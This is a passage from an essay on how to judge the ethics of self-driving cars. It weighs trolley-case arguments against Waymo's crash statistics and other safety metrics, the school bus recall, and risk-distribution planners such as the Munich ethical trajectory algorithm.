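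Human drivers treat pedestrians unequally, so engineers can't avoid the question by training cars to drive as people do. Himmelreich cites a Portland study in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A car that learned from such drivers might yield less often to black pedestrians even if it ignored race in every crash dilemma.

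### Keeling's defence of trolley cases

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies to four arguments against using trolley cases. He grants much of what the critics say about driving but denies that it makes the cases irrelevant.

Keeling rejects the "Not Going to Happen Argument", which holds that trolley cases are irrelevant because automated vehicles will never meet them. He thinks vehicles may well meet some. On a two-lane bridge, for example, a bus might swerve into the car's lane, so that the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. He also argues that trolley cases could still be relevant even if vehicles never met them. Physicists use the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, although no real gas consists of particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. The law is useful because it describes how pressure, volume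 and temperature depend on one another in many real gases. Keeling hopes trolley cases can similarly isolate how the features of an act affect whether it is permissible.

Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, he dies and the pedestrians are unharmed. Accelerating causes less harm, yet braking seems permissible. Keeling concludes that, besides avoiding harm, it matters whether a car kills people or lets them die.

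This reply succeeds, because a case can reveal a moral consideration without ever happening. Keeling aims the example at De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, but it is less effective against them, because their claim that a driver's "main safety goal" is to avoid harm doesn't imply that nothing else matters. The comparison with physics is also limited, because nobody can measure how far the right choice in a real crash departs from the right choice in an idealised one, as physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law.

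The "Moral Difference Argument" is that real collisions involve considerations missing from trolley cases, such as responsibility and risk. Keeling answers that whether letting someone die matters morally doesn't depend on what else matters. That is right, but how much it matters can depend on those other considerations. For example, five pedestrians may have a weaker claim to protection if they caused the danger.

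On risk, he appeals to the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. The car doesn't know which of several possible worlds $\omega_i$ it is in. In one the pedestrian steps out, and in another she stays on the kerb. The best-known rule tells it to choose the action with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability the car assigns to world $\omega_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of the action's outcome $x_i$ in that world. Keeling says that trolley cases are relevant only to $u$. They help to settle, for instance, whether killing is worse than letting die, and calculating an expected value requires first deciding what has value.

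Risk therefore does not make trolley cases irrelevant, but some considerations arise only when there is risk. Suppose one manoeuvre gives one person a 10% chance of dying, and another gives ten people a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 either way, yet it may matter whether one person bears the whole risk. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough for $u$ to include such facts, but a case in which everyone's fate is certain can't show how much those facts matter.

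In the engineering argument known as the "Impossible Deliberation Argument", Himmelreich argues that trolley cases suit software with explicit rules, whereas neural networks, which learn without them, are now prominent. Keeling concedes that this is decisive against algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. One such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben, chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. If swerving gives two people survival chances of 90% and 20%, and braking gives each of them 50%, the car brakes. A real car could rarely determine how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival.

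Keeling argues that trolley cases can still help to explain what makes an action right, and that engineers and philosophers can use that explanation when they design a car, even if the car never reasons with it. He mentions Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which allows a bystander to divert a trolley because the event that saves the five also kills the one, but forbids pushing a man off a footbridge because his death is a mere means of saving them. This reply works too, but it gives up on using trolley cases to decide what a car should do. Keeling may also concede too much about engineering, since many planners still minimise an explicit sum of costs.

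The last of the four arguments, the "Wrong Question Argument", is that society needs a political answer instead of a moral one. Himmelreich thinks people disagree too much about morality for any answer based on trolley cases to win broad acceptance, so they need a compromise. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, because if a society chose immoral principles for its cars, there would be a moral reason to reject its choice. He also notes that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and the public accepts them.

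Part of this reply misinterprets Himmelreich. Keeling takes "social choice" in the economists' sense, as a procedure that derives a collective ranking from individual preferences, but Nyholm explains that Himmelreich meant something closer to democratic deliberation. Keeling's main point, that a collective judgement can be immoral, still holds, and it also counts against the majority-agreement standard.

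### Finding what matters and scoring a system

Keeling sees two obvious uses for trolley cases in this debate: to argue that some feature of an action matters morally, and to refute theories about which features matter. A case need not be typical to serve either purpose, and an unusual one is often better because it separates considerations that normally occur together. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, whose work Nyholm discusses, use the early trolley papers to distinguish people already involved in an impending crash from those who are not. An engineer could take account of that distinction without giving a car a trolley problem to solve.

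Using dilemmas to score a system is different, because a tester wants to infer from the system's answers how it will behave elsewhere. The cases therefore have to resemble those other situations or predict behaviour in them. The ideal gas law helps engineers design engines, but nobody would certify an engine by calculating how it would run on an ideal gas. Keeling can say that it doesn't matter whether a car ever meets a trolley case because he isn't testing the car, but it matters a great deal to a tester, and the objections about rarity, certainty and missing options apply again in full. LaCroix also directs his criticism at the use of dilemmas for scoring.

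A defender could try to extend Keeling's argument to testing. If it matters whether a car kills people or lets them die, a tester could present two cases that differ only in this respect and see whether the system's choice changes. This would reasonably test the system's sensitivity to one consideration, provided someone had first shown that the consideration matters, but it would not produce a general score for ethics.

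The Moral Machine is poorly suited even to this narrow test. Kamm points out that philosophers construct trolley cases carefully to bring out particular distinctions, and that many self-driving dilemmas fail to track these distinctions. A car that stays on course, like Foot's tram driver, kills the people it hits rather than letting them die. On Foot's analysis, the driver is choosing between killing some people and killing others, so the distinction between killing and letting die gives a car no reason to prefer staying on course. The preference distance $D$ still rewards a system for slightly preferring to stay on course.

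Nyholm, one of the early critics, now recommends that ethicists use trolley cases as one method among several. That is sensible advice for working out principles, but a benchmark made entirely of crash dilemmas departs from it by using no other method.

### What dilemmas reveal about people

An unrepresentative test can still be useful if it predicts the right things. An optician's chart doesn't look like a road, but a person who can't read it will probably have trouble with road signs. Psychologists have looked for a similar link between people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person must die to save several, and their wider moral outlook.

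Researchers commonly call the decision to sacrifice one person to save five "utilitarian". Utilitarians hold that everyone should maximise total welfare and count each person's welfare equally. If the label fits, people who make this choice should also show more impartial concern for others in the rest of their lives. *Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) reports that Kahane and his colleagues found either no relation or a negative one between answers to the dilemmas and several measures of impartial concern. These measures included willingness to give money to people in need in poor countries and rejection of the idea that one's own family or compatriots come first. The paper also cites evidence that people who set aside the rule against harming in these dilemmas are no more likely to set aside rules about lying.

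Kahane explains that people can choose the sacrifice for many reasons. Most think an emergency can outweigh an otherwise binding rule, which is ordinary morality. Few of them would kill fifty people to save fifty-one, though a utilitarian should. Some studies found that psychopaths choose the sacrifice unusually often, and Kahane doubts that they do so because they care unusually about the greater good. In some of the dilemmas, the sacrifice also saves the life of the person choosing.

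Kahane thinks far-fetched dilemmas can help isolate moral considerations, and that his objections would still apply if the dilemmas were highly realistic. If the same holds for cars, better graphics or more accurate physics would not by themselves make scores on crash dilemmas informative about how a car approaches a crosswalk.

The parallel is only partial, because Kahane's argument is about utilitarian thinking in people, and software could be more consistent. If a planner uses the same cost weights in every situation, a high weight on pedestrian safety will affect both how it crashes and how it passes a crosswalk, so its choices in dilemmas might predict its ordinary driving fairly well. There is much less reason to expect this of a language model, whose answers to written dilemmas may have little to do with how a car it controls would brake. Researchers could test whether dilemmas predict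 ordinary driving by scoring several driving systems on them, then measuring how much room the same systems leave cyclists and how fast they approach crosswalks.

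## Crash rates and other safety metrics as the standard

A system's ordinary driving injures some number of people per million miles, whatever it chooses in a crash dilemma. On a rival view, a vehicle is ethical to the extent that it harms fewer people than the driving it replaces. This standard has clear advantages over a survey score. Whether a crash broke someone's leg is a matter of fact, so testers don't need to rely on majority opinion. The test cases are also typical of driving, because each kind of situation is recorded as often as the vehicle meets it.

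### Matching a fleet with human drivers

The usual comparison divides crashes by miles for each side:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{fleet crashes}/\text{fleet miles}}{\text{human crashes}/\text{human miles}}$$

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes this figure and updates it regularly. The figure depends heavily on which human crashes and miles it includes.

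Human crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in Phoenix is 0.56, which is 71% below the local human rate but would be 92% below the human rate in San Francisco. The company therefore uses human data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles.

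Comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers should account for crash severity because minor crashes are reported differently for each. Companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and until June 2025 this included very light contact. Human crash figures come from police records, which omit most scrapes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 736 crashes of level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparisons are fairer when they cover only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

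NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. If it does this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, removing the adjustment would still leave Waymo with an overall reduction in injury crashes of about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

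Crash rates for autonomous fleets and human drivers are comparable only if they count the same thing. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Chen and colleagues' human baseline of about 2.1 per million miles counts crashes, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look much more dangerous by comparison.

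### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and somewhat too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human crash rate.

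| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These figures count every crash, regardless of who was at fault. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was only 48% in front-to-rear crashes (88 instead of 169), where a careful car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

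The company's own researchers produced these figures from public crash reports, which outsiders can check, using methods from peer-reviewed papers that covered fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these papers. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Over 56.7 million miles, they found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

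Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and their paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They read the description of each automated vehicle's crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. At least two of the three authors had to agree on the coding, and they counted doubtful cases against the automated vehicles.

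In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, the reduction for all crashes was only 35%.

The two analyses differ more for cyclists. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 65 injury crashes with cyclists over its 271.3 million miles, and its vehicles had nine. But human drivers in the IIHS data collided with cyclists only 0.05 times per million miles, which would give about 14 crashes over that distance, and nine is not clearly fewer than that. Waymo's estimate is higher partly because it adds unreported injuries and gives more weight to dense districts, where cycling is probably more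 common. These adjustments are reasonable, but the claim that Waymo's cars are far safer for cyclists depends on them much more than the overall result does.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because fewer people are there to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

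Insurance claims are useful because liability insurers pay mainly when the party they insure is at fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. They were still 86% and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features.

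All of this evidence is about Waymo. US law does not require operators to publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's competitors release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do.

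The human baseline is also low for an ethical standard, because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". In some of its other research, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger, which is closer to the careful and competent driver in some legal standards. Researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

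### How many miles a death rate takes

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet could avoid them for a long time by luck. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the probability of none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below $r$, a fleet with no deaths must drive so far that a fleet with rate $r$ would have had at most a 5% chance of the same clean record:

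$$e^{-rm} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{r}$$

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. At the 2022 human rate of 1.34 given by Chen and colleagues, it would have to drive about 224 million.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall between those two figures, but its record is not clean. According to the Arizona news report *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes from 2021 to 2024. Neither source covers the first five months of 2025, so one death is a minimum. After one death, a fleet needs more miles to prove the same point, because the relevant chance is now that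 of one death or none:

$$e^{-rm}(1 + rm) \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{4.74}{r}$$

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, which Waymo has not driven.

The national death rate is a poor baseline for city taxis, though. The IIHS data contain 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. To pass against this baseline, a fleet needs about 215 million miles if it has had one fatal crash and about 286 million if it has had two. Waymo has enough miles to pass with one but falls just short with two. The result is too fragile to rely on because one more crash could reverse it, and Waymo itself says that it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

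Estimating a death rate precisely is much harder than showing that it is below a given limit. To know a rate to within about 20%, researchers need to observe roughly $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the national rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion.

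Waymo's vehicles have driven enough miles to show whether they have fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers in the same places. They have not yet driven enough to show this for deaths or for some less common types of crash. For example, they had nine head-on crashes with airbag deployments where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

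The software also changes too quickly for each release to build up enough miles for a crash comparison. Waymo's totals combine all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. These totals are evidence about the company's driving so far, but a new release starts with no miles.

### Measures that do not wait for crashes

Developers can test new software in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo ran this test itself, and the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

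Testers can also count dangerous moments on real roads, which are much more common than crashes. Time to collision is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. For a vehicle following another at a distance $d$, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}}$$

A car at 50 km/h that is 20 metres behind a cyclist at 20 km/h is closing at 8.3 metres per second, so its time to collision is 2.4 seconds. A tester picks a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and counts how often the car falls below it. But once the car pulls out to pass, the two are no longer on course to collide. The car could then pass 30 centimetres from the cyclist without falling below the threshold, even though she would be in serious danger if she wobbled. A car following two metres behind another on a motorway also has no finite time to collision while their speeds match.

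Hard braking is even easier to record. A tester counts each time the vehicle slows more sharply than a set limit, which often means it detected a problem late. But braking hard for a child is correct, and a car that never brakes hard may be failing to detect children. A developer could improve the score by making the car slower to brake, which would make it more dangerous. Both measures are proxies, useful only to the extent that worse scores go with more crashes.

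Formal safe-distance rules set limits in advance instead of counting close calls. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For a car following another, RSS requires a gap large enough to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

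Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula uses the worst case for that time, in which the rear car accelerates at a rate $a$. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. If the formula gives a negative value, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. The rear car takes half a second to react and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The formula requires a gap of about 23 metres if the rear car is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and about 14 metres if it is sure to brake at 6 m/s² or more.

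RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the car can't see well. The rules aim to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but only if other road users stay within the assumed limits. RSS is stricter than a crash rate in one respect, because a tester can fault a car for following too closely even if nothing happens. Larger margins protect people from more kinds of bad driving but make the car slower and more hesitant, so choosing their size is a value judgement, like setting a planner's cost weights.

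### The lives that delay would cost

The best argument for making safety the whole standard is that other concerns look small beside the number of deaths. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people compare automated vehicles with an idealised version of their own driving, and that demanding perfection from machines delays a technology that would save lives.

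Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which deploying automated vehicles when they are slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Road crashes kill about 115 Americans a day, or about 42,000 a year. If, for example, automated vehicles did a tenth of the driving and were 20% less deadly than people, they would prevent about 840 deaths a year. Waiting five years for a better system would then mean about 4,200 more deaths, assuming that earlier deployment would not change when the better system arrived.

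That last condition may not hold. Teoh and colleagues point out that single crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two programmes, Uber's in 2018 and later Cruise's, after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian. If an early launch leads to a crash that delays the technology by years, the launch could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But early driving also gives developers experience that can speed up improvement.

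More traffic could also reduce the benefit. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but this figure is too low. If its vehicles crash 80% less often than people, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced. That seems unlikely, although the calculation leaves out any crashes that extra traffic would cause among other drivers.

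The larger uncertainty is about deaths. The argument depends on lives saved, but the fleet has driven only enough miles to establish a reduction in injuries. Still, a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death makes a large reduction in deaths likely. Ignoring that evidence until the fleet has driven billions of miles would be unreasonable, and there is a strong moral case for letting vehicles with such a record replace human drivers.

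But a city can be right to allow a fleet that prevents many injuries and still find some of its driving unacceptable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman and William Widen argue that the definition of safety should also require a vehicle to conform to legal and ethical constraints. One of their concerns is that a good average can hide negligent driving. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 deaths a year but kills one person by driving through a red light it had correctly recognised. It still saves 99 lives on balance. Yet a human driver who killed someone this way could not defend herself by pointing to her years of careful driving, or to the crashes a worse driver would have had. An average can also improve while some road users bear a larger share of the remaining risk.

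The death at the red light is itself a harm, so anyone who wants to minimise harm should want the fault fixed. The example therefore does not refute the view that only harm matters. It does count against using the crash rate as the measure, because a fleet can have an excellent rate whether or not its developer fixes the fault.

### Passing school buses without a crash

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district's bus cameras showed Waymo's vehicles repeatedly passing stopped school buses. A similar incident in Atlanta prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The district then documented 19 violations. In one, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a vehicle stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

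Government Technology reports that five of the 19 came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features that keep the vehicles from delaying priority vehicles. If those features contributed to the fault, a rule that usually helps other road users interfered with one that protects children.

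The violations continued after the recall. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had confirmed 24 by 20 January 2026. NHTSA later opened another inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

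The company also says that nobody reported an injury from the fault behind the recall, so the violations add nothing to its injury-crash rate. Even if each pass had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, the 24 passes would add only 0.024 expected injuries to a record of about 180 injury crashes. Someone who judged the fleet only by that record would have almost no reason to object to how it drove around school buses.

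Comparing the vehicles with human drivers would not necessarily expose the fault either. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a bus in Austin. Three cars then passed the bus on the other side of the road. The Waymo vehicle prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and another car passed while it waited. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the car behind it.

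People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. The automated vehicle did rather well compared with those drivers, since it at least stopped and asked. Waymo made a similar comparison when it announced the recall, saying that the November update had made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. To test that claim, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's vehicles met and how often human drivers pass stopped buses. Even if the claim is true, other people's lawbreaking is a poor excuse for a fleet whose owner knows about the fault and can correct it in every vehicle.

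Someone who thinks that only harm matters can explain much of why these violations are serious. Children step into the road because they expect traffic to stop, and that expectation protects them only if nearly every driver obeys. Passing a stopped school bus weakens this protection even when no child is there. This is a good argument, but it relies on the value of a shared rule, which crash counts don't measure, so a tester would have to check whether the vehicle followed the rule.

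Waymo treated its conduct as separate from its crash record. When it announced the recall, it said that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes Waymo as saying in the same statement that high standards mean recognising "when our behavior should be better".

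Legal and cautious driving can also cause problems that a crash rate doesn't measure. In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation knocked out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and vehicles stood still with their hazard lights on, several at the same intersections, while people had to drive around them.

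Slotkin uses the blackout to show that people judge automated vehicles unfairly. Waymo's vehicles got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without a crash or injury, yet the stalled cars made the news and the day's road deaths did not. He is right about the imbalance in attention. But cars that block an intersection delay everyone behind them, which could include an ambulance, and the fleet's crash rate would not include a patient who died during the delay.

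## Measuring how risk is shared among road users

Total road deaths don't show how risk is shared among road users. Suppose automated vehicles replace human drivers in a city, and yearly road deaths fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30 while deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 30. A different fleet might also bring the total down to 60, with only 12 pedestrian deaths. A comparison of totals would rank the two fleets as equals. Votes on crash dilemmas wouldn't show the difference either, because they concern who should die in a single crash rather than how much danger each group faces over a year.

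Some researchers therefore want to judge a vehicle by how it distributes risk, but the result depends on how they measure risk. By number of deaths, the first fleet makes the two groups equal, at 30 each, although more pedestrians die than before. By deaths per mile, the groups become less equal. If people travel ten times as far by vehicle as on foot, a mile on foot goes from 2.5 times as deadly as a mile by vehicle to ten times as deadly. But if people had also started walking twice as much, each mile on foot would be a quarter less deadly than before, even with 30 pedestrian deaths.

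This gives the city a reason to consider other settings, but it doesn't show that the city should reject the fleet, since going back to human drivers would lead to 40 more deaths a year. Braking earlier and harder for pedestrians might cut their deaths to 15 but cause more rear-end crashes, bringing total deaths to 65. Fewer people would die in total under the original setting, but the German ethics commission would probably object to that setting, because the commission accepted casualty-minimising software only if it lowers the risk to every road user equally.

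In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Geisslinger (2024) reports in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that the fifth is that vehicles should redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users, and the sixth is that developers should manage dilemmas through shared principles of risk distribution. The group wanted vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, to have a similar level of protection to other road users. The imaginary fleet moves away from that goal when measured per mile.

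### Probability times harm

The risk to a person from a manoeuvre is the probability that she will be in a collision, multiplied by the harm she can expect from it:

$$R = p \times H$$

If harm is measured from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible injury), a 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01.

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) describe a path planner they built on this definition. To estimate $p$, a neural network predicts a spread of possible future positions for each road user, and the planner calculates how likely the car is to overlap with them.

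The estimate of $H$ starts from how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. If A and B collide, A's speed changes by

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{u}{1+m_A/m_B}, \qquad u = \sqrt{(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed, $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions and $u$ is their speed relative to each other. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 20 km/h. Her speed changes by about 28 km/h, and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A second formula turns the change into harm:

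$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The team fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on the point of impact. $H$ is in effect the probability of at least a serious injury. The team deliberately left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

Each path covers the next two seconds, so $p$ and $H$ change along it. The planner uses the highest value of $p \times H$ along the path as the person's risk, because adding up the values from each moment would count the same collision many times.

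### Five principles in one planner

The planner compares many possible paths ten times a second. It first rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as another valid path exists. Geisslinger gives the example of a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The simulated car overtook the scooter when no maximum was set, but stayed behind when the maximum was one in ten million, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking scooters.

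Among the remaining paths, the planner adds a risk cost to the usual costs for comfort and progress. If no valid path remains, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone. That cost combines the other four principles. With the terms for total risk and responsibility collected, it is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i + \frac{2w_E}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j| + w_M\Big(\max_i H_i\Big)^{\gamma}$$

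for $n$ people with risks $R_i$. The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ set how much each part counts.

The first part is the average risk, which the planner lowers by reducing the total risk. The factor $1-r_i$ discounts the risk of anyone responsible for the danger. For example, a cyclist who runs a red light might have an $r_i$ of 0.5, so her risk would count half as much. The team keeps $r_i$ below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts against a plan. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small $r_i$ even when they obey the law, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

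The second part, the average gap between two people's risks, represents equal treatment in only one sense. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports one expert's view that pedestrians and vehicle occupants should receive the same consideration. A planner that minimises total risk arguably does this, because it counts everyone's risk equally, even if one person bears most of it.

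The third part gives priority to the worst-off, an idea the team takes from the philosopher John Rawls. It penalises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely. Possible harms are much larger than actual risks, so the team shrinks the harm by raising it to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. In the simulations described below, the car's own average risk was about 0.00003. Shrinking a harm of 0.5 to that size takes a $\gamma$ of about 15, so weighting the three parts equally doesn't give them equal influence.

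### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car can take path A, which passes close to a cyclist, or path B, which runs closer to oncoming traffic. The risks in this example are much larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic readable. Path C is for comparison.

| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total | Highest risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 | **0.05** | 0.04 | 0.03 |
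| B | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.055 | **0.03** | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0** |

Between A and B, the lowest total picks A. Priority for whoever bears the highest risk picks B, and so does equality.

The Munich planner's term for the worst-off may give a different result, because it depends only on how severe the harm would be, regardless of its probability. If a collision would injure the cyclist equally badly on either path, and nobody else could be hurt more severely, the term is the same for both. If path B also brings the car near a lorry, and hitting it would injure the passenger more severely than the cyclist would be injured, the term favours path A, however unlikely that crash is.

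Leaving that term aside, the costs of the two paths are

$$J_A = 0.025\,w_B + 0.03\,w_E \qquad J_B = 0.0275\,w_B + 0.005\,w_E$$

and the planner chooses B if $w_E$ is more than a tenth of $w_B$. If the cyclist is half responsible for the danger and the passenger not at all, $w_E$ has to be more than a quarter of $w_B$. For weights in between, the planner gives a law-abiding cyclist the extra room and refuses it to one who has just run a red light.

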